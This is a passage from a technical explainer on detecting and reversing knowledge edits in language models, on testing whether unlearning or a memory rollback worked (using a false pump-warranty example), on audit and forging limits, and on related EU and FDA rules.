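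For edits made with ROME, EditScope identified the inserted answer in 99% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 98% on GPT-J, 96% on Llama 3 and 91% on Qwen2.5. For the r-ROME variant, the lowest figure was 88.5%. Accuracy stayed above 85% for types of fact absent from the training examples. Youssef and colleagues attribute this mainly to the edited model's unusual confidence in the new answer.

AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, avoids much of this overconfidence. EditScope found only 2% to 3% of AlphaEdit's insertions.

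The method needs less information than other detectors of edited facts, which start from a list of suspected facts, but it does need a clean copy of the model, which was edited to produce the 600 training matrices. It also recovers only part of a fact. In the pump case, that might be "five", without the product or the word "warranty". A separate classifier predicted which of 30 types the fact belonged to, such as a person's employer or a company's headquarters. It was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 27% on Llama 3. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

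### Removing the strongest parts

Youssef and colleagues have no delta to decompose, so they reverse an edit by decomposing the whole edited matrix and deleting its strongest parts. Suppose the original matrix has two parts, with strengths 3 and 1, and an edit adds 9 to the weaker one, making the strengths 3 and 10. Deleting the strongest part removes the edit, along with the original content in that part. But if the edit had added only 1, the strengths would be 3 and 2, and deleting the strongest part would destroy original content and leave the edit in place.

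They tested this on 310 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Reversed, one part deleted | Reversed, best setting | Parts deleted at best setting | Edited answer remains at best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94.5% | 11 | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% | 14 | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 5% | 80% | 15 | 6% |
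| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 63% | 13 | 26% |

On GPT-2 XL, the strongest part of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. On Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 because the edit was spread over several parts. The method did best on the oldest and smallest model, so it may work less well on current ones.

The scores can be too harsh, because answering "footballer" instead of "soccer player" counts as a failure. They also measure whether the model returns to its old answer, not whether that answer was true. The reversal seems to leave the model's other abilities intact, since Llama 3 did about as well on six standard language tests after it as before. However, that comparison was with the edited model, not the original.

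In practice, it is hard to decide how many parts to delete. Youssef and colleagues could find the best number because they knew the original answers. A rough guess would be enough for ROME, since the results hardly change between 10 and 15 parts. For another editor, MEND, deleting one part from each edited matrix in GPT-J reversed 71% of edits, but deleting two reversed only 11%. AlphaEdit's changes don't stand out, so the best setting for Llama 3 was to delete 2,162 parts, more than half of each matrix, which reversed 64% of edits.

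### Undoing chosen edits and keeping the rest

Deleting the strongest parts removes good edits as well as bad ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that undoes only the edits the operator lists. The operator has to supply the list as questions about the affected facts, but doesn't need the original model or the editing history.

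The method decomposes the edited matrix and takes its strongest 256 or 512 parts, each consisting of two vectors and a strength. It multiplies each number in the vectors by a gate between 0 and 1, then rescales each vector to its original length. It trains the gates so that the model's answers to the listed questions match those of the edited model with all the strongest parts deleted, which stands in for the original model. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the last one in the subject's name, where ROME stores its key.

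Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model, then tried to undo 50 of them. They compared the gates with re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to write the stand-in's answers over the unwanted ones. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of the other 50 facts for which the model's next token stayed the same. The second is the percentage of the 50 unwanted facts for which the next token matched the original model's. CounterFact and ZsRE are two standard collections of facts for testing editors, and MEMIT extends ROME by spreading each edit over several layers.

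| Edits | Repair | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | Gates | 74 / 96 | 90 / 84 | 84 / 76 |
| ROME, CounterFact | Re-editing | 85 / 85 | 94 / 81 | 91 / 76 |
| ROME, ZsRE | Gates | 77 / 97 | 93 / 95 | 87 / 73 |
| ROME, ZsRE | Re-editing | 47 / 99 | 77 / 97 | 86 / 61 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | Gates | 84 / 82 | 70 / 62 | 55 / 59 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | Re-editing | 90 / 79 | 84 / 65 | 77 / 59 |

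On CounterFact, re-editing generally preserved more of the other facts than the gates did and undid unwanted edits about as well. On ZsRE, the gates usually preserved more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing does more damage there because the same subjects recur and the method doesn't account for earlier edits. Both methods worked less well on MEMIT edits in the newer models, probably because MEMIT spreads its edits across layers.

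These figures come from reworded questions, the same ones the method used to train the gates. The ROME-edited models returned to their old answers less often when asked in the exact words of the original edit. On CounterFact, the rate was 59% for GPT-2 XL, 49% for Mistral and 46% for Llama 3. An operator who doesn't know the original wording of the false fact could therefore test a repair, find that it works, and still leave the error in place for some customers.

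Undoing a single edit is easier. In tests on GPT-J and Llama 2, using ROME to make edits from the CounterFact dataset, the gates left about 93% of the other edited facts unchanged, while re-editing left 98% to 99% unchanged. For one wrong warranty period, re-editing would be simpler and safer.

### Damage from accumulated edits

The more edits a model has received, the harder it is to separate them. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test after 1,000 edits, again undoing 50. They left out ROME, which performs poorly after so many successive edits, but included SimIE, which adjusts ROME's changes to account for earlier ones. The results below are for CounterFact, in the same format as before.

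| Editor and model | Gates, 100 edits | Gates, 1,000 edits | Re-editing, 100 edits | Re-editing, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimIE, GPT-2 XL | 73 / 98 | 36 / 92 | 90 / 84 | 75 / 78 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 84 / 84 | 76 / 80 | 96 / 81 | 89 / 79 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 57 / 50 | 44 / 55 | 79 / 51 | 56 / 62 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 | 55 / 59 | 28 / 30 | 77 / 59 | 100 / 0 |

The rollback still mostly removes the unwanted edits, but it also removes more of the good ones. Jiang and colleagues think each edit occupies only a few entries in the strongest parts of the matrix, and that these entries overlap more as edits build up.

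In the last row, the edits had badly damaged the model. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the KL divergence between Llama 3's predictions about the unwanted facts and the original model's was more than four times as high as after 100 edits. Re-editing then changed none of the answers, so it scored 100 for preservation and 0 for reversal.

The number of edits matters less when all of them are removed at once. Youssef and colleagues reversed 81% of AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL, whether the model had received one edit or 1,000. For MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, the share fell from 55% for single edits to about 48% for 1,000.

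### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a single mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, on 3,000 ROME edits at once. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one, to remove few weights and to keep predictions close to the original model's.

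On GPT-2 XL, the finished mask removed 10% of the matrix's weights and reversed 82% of 1,700 edits that it had not been trained on. The share ranged from about 75% to 90% depending on the type of fact. Here "reversed" means only that the original answer became more probable than the inserted one. The mask restored the original model's top prediction, a stricter test, for 77% of the edits. The mask for Llama 3.2 reversed 79% of new edits, and the one for Qwen2.5 reversed 68%.

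The mask also repaired some side effects. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 17.8 on Wikipedia text before editing. A ROME edit raised this to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. In the worst case Holmov and colleagues list, one edit raised perplexity to nearly 22 million, and the mask reduced it to 55. ROME had hardly damaged Llama 3.2, and the mask made that model's perplexity slightly worse, from 9.6 to 10.1.

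The same mask works for many facts, so it can't contain the old answer to each. It also reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL for types of fact it had never seen, which suggests that it didn't just learn to favour answers common in its training set. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit hides the old fact without erasing it. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times as strong as the original layer's contribution to the old one. Later attention layers then concentrated on this stronger signal, and the old answer no longer reached the output. When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

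ROME's formula makes the edited matrix return the new value v for the key k, whatever it returned before, so no calculation on that matrix alone can recover the old value. The old answer has to come from elsewhere, such as other layers that also learned the fact during training.

### Would this work on a neural memory?

All these experiments edited ordinary language models. We can only infer whether the methods would work on a neural memory by looking at how such a memory writes, and most of the signs are discouraging.

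The shape of the updates is somewhat encouraging, since a write under the delta rule is rank-one, like a ROME edit. MEND is a closer comparison for Titans because it also derives its changes from gradients. EditScope identified more than 99% of MEND's insertions, and deleting one part from each edited matrix reversed over 70% of them. But each test involved one strong edit to a model that had learned everything else in ordinary training. In a neural memory, the correct facts are written in the same way as the false one, so there is no reason to expect the brochure's update to stand out.

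The brochure's update would also have faded, to about 37% of its original strength in the earlier example with a thousand later updates. If all the updates were equally large when written and their keys didn't overlap, each of the later ones would now be stronger, so deleting the strongest parts first would remove all thousand before reaching the brochure's. If the keys did overlap, each part would mix several documents, and deleting it would damage the memory of all of them.

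Removing every edit at once is seldom useful for a neural memory. The starting weights normally come with the released model, so even an operator who saved nothing can reset the memory exactly. A shared mask would add little, because good and bad writes use the same mechanism and the mask would probably suppress both.

There may also be no earlier fact left to restore. ROME's test edits replaced facts that the model had learned in training and probably stored in several places. A small supplier's warranty terms, however, might exist only in the memory. If an earlier document had stored "two years" and the brochure overwrote it, no second copy would remain for a mask or a set of gates to uncover. These methods could then at most stop the assistant from saying "five years".

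Selective reversal might transfer better, because the operator knows which question to repair. The gates would still need a stand-in for the memory as it would be without the brochure. The starting weights are a poor stand-in because they also lack everything the memory has correctly learned. As with other approximate methods, the operator could first test selective reversal on a copy of the memory, using an invented fact.

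If an operator knows the right answer, it is simpler to feed the memory a correct document about the pump. This is equivalent to re-editing and uses the memory's normal way of writing. But it would leave the brochure's other claims in place, and each further correction would risk disturbing other facts in the memory.

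## Checking that a rollback worked

Checking that a rollback worked takes more than one right answer about the pump's warranty. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluates removals on three scales: suppression of the target, preservation of neighbouring knowledge, and stability afterwards. For a memory that keeps learning, stability includes being able to learn new facts.

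| What to test | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted influence is gone | Answers to direct, reworded and indirect questions; membership and relearning tests | The reference memory, and the memory from before the rollback |
| The good updates survive | Answers about facts from other updates, especially on related subjects | The reference memory |
| The memory still learns | Recall of new facts after reading new documents | The reference memory after reading the same documents |

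The reference memory's score shows what a good score is, which isn't always the lowest one. Running the same test on the memory from before the rollback shows whether the test can detect the brochure. If it can't, failing to detect the brochure after the rollback isn't evidence that the rollback removed it.

An operator who can't replay the whole log can test the removal procedure on an invented brochure. The operator feeds the brochure to only one of two copies of the memory, then feeds both copies the same later documents. After removing the brochure's effects from the first copy, the operator can compare it with the second, which never received the brochure. These tests are worthwhile because nearly all published results on removal come from fine-tuned language models and image classifiers, not from memories updated during use.

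### Why silence is weak evidence

The operator should compare probabilities as well as answers, as when looking for what an update changed. A rollback could lower the probability of "five years" from 60% to 40%, just below that of "two years", and rewording the question could make "five years" the most likely answer again.

Automatic scores can also miss a fact that still appears in the model's answers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) used Negative Preference Optimization to train a small Llama model to forget a tenth of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The probability of the original answers fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and their overlap with the model's new answers fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Yet when asked about one author's language, the model answered "She mainly writes in English", a reworded version of the fact it should have forgotten.

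Questions therefore need to vary. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that rewording questions, or putting unrelated questions before them, drew more knowledge out of a model than a benchmark's standard questions did. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores a forgotten fact by the worst result across its rewordings, since a single leak shows that the fact can still be recovered. For facts the model should keep, it uses the average, because a reworded question can prompt an equally good answer in different words.

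Some questions depend on a fact without asking for it directly. A customer could ask when cover ends on a pump bought in 2026, and the answer "2031" would reveal that the system still uses the false five-year term. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three language models and found that forgotten facts leaked through questions that require several steps of reasoning. The facts were often easy to recover, and sometimes easier to recover through these questions than through direct ones. The benchmark did not include questions in other languages.

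*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for sets of remaining facts that together imply the removed one, and counts a set as broken if the model has lost at least one fact in it. Breaking these sets is a sensible goal when nobody should be able to work out the removed fact. It is too strict for removing a document, because the reference memory may support the same conclusion from other sources. The operator should instead ask the rolled-back memory and the reference memory the same indirect questions and compare the answers.

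The same paper measures damage to good knowledge by sampling 30 facts that lie within three links of each removed fact's subject or object. For the pump, these might include its power rating, its supplier's address and the warranties of the supplier's other products. A rollback is more likely to damage these facts than facts chosen at random from the whole memory.

### Membership tests

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model learned from a text, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. To check that a private letter was removed, the operator could compare it with 99 similar letters that were never used to update the memory. If no trace remains and the letters are alike, the private letter has a 1% chance of being ranked most probable of the 100. Ranking first would therefore be strong evidence of a trace, but ranking fiftieth would be only weak evidence of removal,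 because the test may miss a trace that remains.

*UNO* (2025) gives an example of an insensitive test, which uses an attack that tries to identify training examples. The paper defines the attack's advantage as the largest gap between the share of training examples it catches and the share of other examples it wrongly flags. In one experiment, the advantage was about 6% for both the original and the unlearned models, so the attack was right about 53% of the time. A company could have reported the same reassuring figure without removing anything.

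*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use only the unlearned model from attacks that also use the original model and compare the two. The second kind is a stronger test because it has more access, so the operator should use it to check a rollback. An attacker who obtains an old snapshot can make the same comparison, which makes deleted material easier to identify.

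Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the removal method rather than a single removal. In each run, they add a random half of a set of candidate batches to the training data, train the model, and then unlearn that half. An auditor guesses from the final model which batches were in that half, abstaining when unsure. If the guesses are reliably better than chance, the method leaves traces of the removed data, and a formula converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, the parameter in certified removal.

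On images and Shakespeare's text, certified methods gave very small lower bounds on ε. Uncertified methods, including gradient ascent and further training on the kept data, often gave bounds above 50 or 60. An ε of 50 lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is no meaningful guarantee. A small bound doesn't confirm a guarantee either, because a better audit might find a larger one.

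The method requires training and removing data many times, which takes a lot of compute for a large model but less for a small memory. An operator could write 10 of 20 invented letters to a copy of the memory, remove them, and have a colleague guess which 10 they were. A colleague guessing at random would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of naming all 10 correctly.

### Bringing the material back

A relearning test trains the repaired model a little more and checks whether the removed material returns. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) retrained several unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten TOFU questions, then tested them on the rest. They also trained separate copies to sort news articles by subject, to see whether unlearning had harmed the models' ability to learn. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The forgetting score measures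 overlap with the original answers, so lower is better, though common words probably keep it above zero.

| Unlearning method | Forgetting score | Score after retraining | Accuracy on the news task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86.7% |
| RMU | 14 | 88 | 79.7% |
| NPO | 18 | 18 | 83.5% |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept data | 19 | 45 | 82.0% |
| The same, with an ordinary defence | 19 | 24 | 78.9% |
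| The same, with the new defence | 18 | 25 | 85.2% |

RMU had the lowest score before retraining, but retraining brought nearly everything back. The ordinary defence made recovery harder, but it also made the model worse at learning something new, so resistance to relearning can be a sign of damage. It trained the model to suppress the forgotten answers after a rehearsed round of relearning, while keeping its other answers close to those of a model that had skipped that round, which penalized useful changes too. The new defence gives the comparison model the same update first. An operator testing whether a memory still learns should likewise give it and the comparison memory the same new documents before comparing them.

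The test also needs a control, because any healthy model will learn an answer that appears in the retraining text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on the forgotten material and compared how quickly they learned it with how quickly a model that had never seen it did. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO relearned the material rapidly. Those unlearned with the paper's own method took longer, but still relearned it faster than the control. Li and colleagues, who retrained models on some forgotten facts and tested them on others, found much better results for NPO. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material weakened the unlearning achieved by both its own method and a strong rival.

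Retraining can bring back removed knowledge even when the training text is about a different subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model with 7 billion parameters forget ten invented authors, then tried to recover their full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other questions about those authors recovered nothing, even though the questions mentioned the names. Training on identically phrased questions that asked for different authors' names recovered the forgotten names after a few updates. Yoon and colleagues explain this by showing that similarly worded texts change the weights in similar directions.

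A neural memory undergoes this kind of retraining in ordinary use. The assistant may read a dozen correct brochures laid out like the bad one, each giving the warranty of another pump. The operator should therefore feed such documents to a copy of the repaired memory and repeat the warranty questions as it reads them. Recovery can rise and then fall, so Yoon and colleagues check every step and report the highest value.

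Saving the model in a more compact format can also undo a removal. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. With N bits, these lie a step of Δ apart:

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ

*QUAIL* (2026) explains that a change much smaller than the quantization step often disappears in rounding. Suppose weights range from −1 to 1 and a removal moves one of them from 0.30 to 0.26. With four bits the step is 0.125, so both values round to 0.25 and the removal doesn't change the stored weight. With eight bits the step is about 0.008 and the two values stay distinct.

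The effect of rounding on forgotten knowledge differs between methods. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that four-bit rounding brought forgotten knowledge back for every gradient-based method it tested, raising its score by 0.06 to 0.07. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for forgotten knowledge rose by 9.4 points on a set of news articles but fell by 5.4 on a set of books. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting mostly survived at both eight and four bits. The operator can check their own system by running the tests on the memory in the format that customers will use.

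### A database deletion that left a remainder

Even with explicit memory, deletion can be incomplete. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) built models that look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. The training loss excludes the looked-up values, so the model is under little pressure to store them in its weights. Deleting a fact's database entry should then be enough to make the model forget it.

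In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (July 2026), Raeesi and Roed tested whether a model could still answer questions about a fact after it was deleted from the model's database. They ran 12,228 deletions across thirteen databases, counting each wording of a question separately. Each deletion removed every entry that stated the fact, including entries that used other names for its subject or relation. They asked each question with the full database, after the deletion, and after the deletion with lookup switched off. If the model still answers correctly with lookup off, the answer must come from its weights, and if it answers correctly after the deletion only with lookup on, the answer must come from something still in the database.

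The weights gave the deleted answer in just 0.11% of cases. With lookup on, the remainder depended on what else the database contained.

| Database | Right answers before deletion | Right answers after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Entries under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Added entries with similar subjects but other answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
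| Added entries that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one case, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The model then found an entry for the "seat of government" and still answered correctly. They call such answers retrieval artifacts, because none of the entries the model found stated the deleted fact. Artifacts accounted for nearly all the correct answers that depended on lookup. Complete deletion would produce this pattern, so the result confirms that the procedure removed the intended entries.

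Raeesi and Roed built twelve small databases, with about 100 to 240 facts each, and tested one model with 382 million parameters. When no entry was similar enough to the query, their system used the closest one anyway, which probably increased the remainder. They measured the 0.11% by asking questions, so it could also miss knowledge that brief retraining would bring out.

The operator can adapt the three conditions by asking about the warranty with the repaired memory attached and then with its starting weights, each time with text notes and document search on and off. If the assistant answers "five years" only when the notes are on, the error is in a note, and another rollback of the neural memory won't help.

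### Why the weights cannot prove a removal

All these tests can reveal a failed removal, but it is harder to prove to an outsider that a removal succeeded. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting the weights cannot prove this, because training can produce the same weights with or without the data in question.

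For example, in the memory with one weight, reading either the brochure or the dealer's page writes the value 1 under the same key, so the weight is 1 either way. If a model counts as having unlearned the brochure whenever its weights could have arisen without it, then a memory that read the brochure has already unlearned it, and the company doesn't need to do anything. The same weight would count as both containing the brochure's influence and being free of it.

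A training log doesn't prove that the rollback worked either. The company holds the real log, so it can replace "brochure" with "dealer's page" at the relevant step, and an auditor who reruns that step will still get the recorded weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For an update that had used an unwanted image, they drew many random batches without the image and chose the one that produced the most similar weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining difference in weights was about 10⁻⁶. Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients resemble one another. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that a company can prove it only by showing that it ran the right procedure.

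Later work disputes how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger than the differences that arise when someone honestly repeats the training. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a random example has almost no chance of working as a forgery, but a dishonest company could still engineer one that does. Bit-exact replay would expose even small errors, but it would not expose the swap in the one-weight memory, because the two writes are identical.

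A company could instead offer statistics about its model's behaviour as evidence. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) measured how much less probable each text was after unlearning than under the original model, and checked whether this separated the deleted texts from the kept ones. They scored eleven unlearning methods on this separation, forgetting, retention, and whether outsiders could detect the deletion. No method passed all four tests, though NPO, for example, failed only on retention.

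The proposed remedy shows the limits of such evidence, because it improves the audit scores while the model that learned the deleted text stays in service behind a filter. It first trains the model to widen the gap that the audit measures. When a user asks a question, the original model then drafts an answer, and the system rejects drafts that the audit would flag.

The alternative is to verify the procedure. A simple version uses hashes, which are short values computed from data that change if the data changes. The company computes a hash for each log entry, includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation, and regularly gives the latest hash to an outside party. If the company later alters an old entry, its hashes will no longer match the one the outside party holds. This check can show that the log hasn't changed since the company wrote it, but not that the entries were true.

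Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, assume that the company may cheat, so they have it prove cryptographically that it trained the model on a certain dataset, that it ran the agreed removal procedure, and that the deleted record is absent from the new dataset. Each proof is short, and a user can check it without repeating the training. Hash chains let users check that the company hasn't put the record back later. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a related system designed to resist two published forging methods.

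These proofs still require trust in several things:

- The agreed procedure has to work. Eisenhofer and colleagues can prove that a company subtracted a logged delta correctly, although subtraction leaves traces in later updates.
- Each record needs its own identifier. A company could add the same letter again under an invented user's name, and Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open.
- The proof covers only the declared model and dataset. It can't show that the company has destroyed every other copy.

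Scale is another obstacle, since Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their method only on regression models and simple neural networks. For now, a company with a large neural memory is more likely to keep hashed logs and let an independent auditor rerun a sample of updates.

### What the law asks

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organization to erase their personal data without undue delay on grounds such as withdrawn consent, with exceptions such as legal claims. The article doesn't mention model weights. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant given the means people are reasonably likely to use. Membership and extraction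 tests are therefore relevant evidence, though the opinion sets no pass mark. The opinion also says that regulators can order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model.

The EU AI Act's rules on logs and continued learning apply to high-risk systems, which probably do not include an assistant that answers warranty questions. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and no later than August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, so a company should confirm which date applies to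 it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For a device with a neural memory, the plan would need to limit what the memory may learn, and its test protocol would be a natural place for a rollback procedure.

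### A worked acceptance test

The thresholds in this example are illustrative and don't come from any standard. Suppose the operator has subtracted the brochure's delta from the live memory, and a replay has since produced the reference memory on a separate copy. The operator wants to know whether the repaired memory can stay in service while engineers finish testing the reference memory. Each test question goes to a fresh copy of the memory.

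To check that the false figure is gone, the operator tests the system on a random sample of the warranty questions customers really ask, in their own wording. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such questions get the answer "five years", the operator asks 299 and accepts no false answers. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false answers in n questions would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A plan that tolerates one false answer needs 473 questions, and the operator must choose a plan before starting. Fifty rewordings of one question would not count as 50 questions, because they would probably succeed or fail together.

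To check the good updates, the operator asks the repaired and reference memories the same questions about other products and counts where only one of them is right. The number of questions needed is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Here m is the loss the test should rule out, and d is the share of questions that only one of the two memories gets right. Using 1.645 limits the chance of passing a memory with a loss of m to about 5%, and using 0.842 gives a memory with no real loss an 80% chance of passing. With m = 2 percentage points and d = 4%, the formula gives 618 questions, which the operator rounds up to 620.

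To check learning, both memories process the same new documents and are then tested with questions about them. With m = 5 points and d = 10%, the formula gives 247, rounded up to 250.

| Test | Questions | The repaired memory passes if |
|---|---|---|
| False figure gone | 299 | It never says "five years" |
| False figure stays gone | The same 299, after every ten of 100 correct brochures for other pumps | It never says "five years" |
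| Good updates survive | 620 | It has at most four fewer right answers than the reference |
| Memory still learns | 250 | It has at most four fewer right answers than the reference |

Before trusting the first row, the operator runs the same 299 questions on the memory from before the rollback. "Five years" should appear often in those answers. If it also appears occasionally in the reference memory's answers, a limit of zero is too strict, and the operator should compare the two rates instead. If d is larger than expected, the operator should recalculate the limits in the last two rows.

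A sound memory has an 80% chance of passing each of the last two tests, so if the results are independent, it will fail at least one of them about 36% of the time. Raising each chance to 95% takes about 1,080 questions on good updates and 430 on new facts. Asking the extra questions is a small burden compared with withdrawing a working memory.
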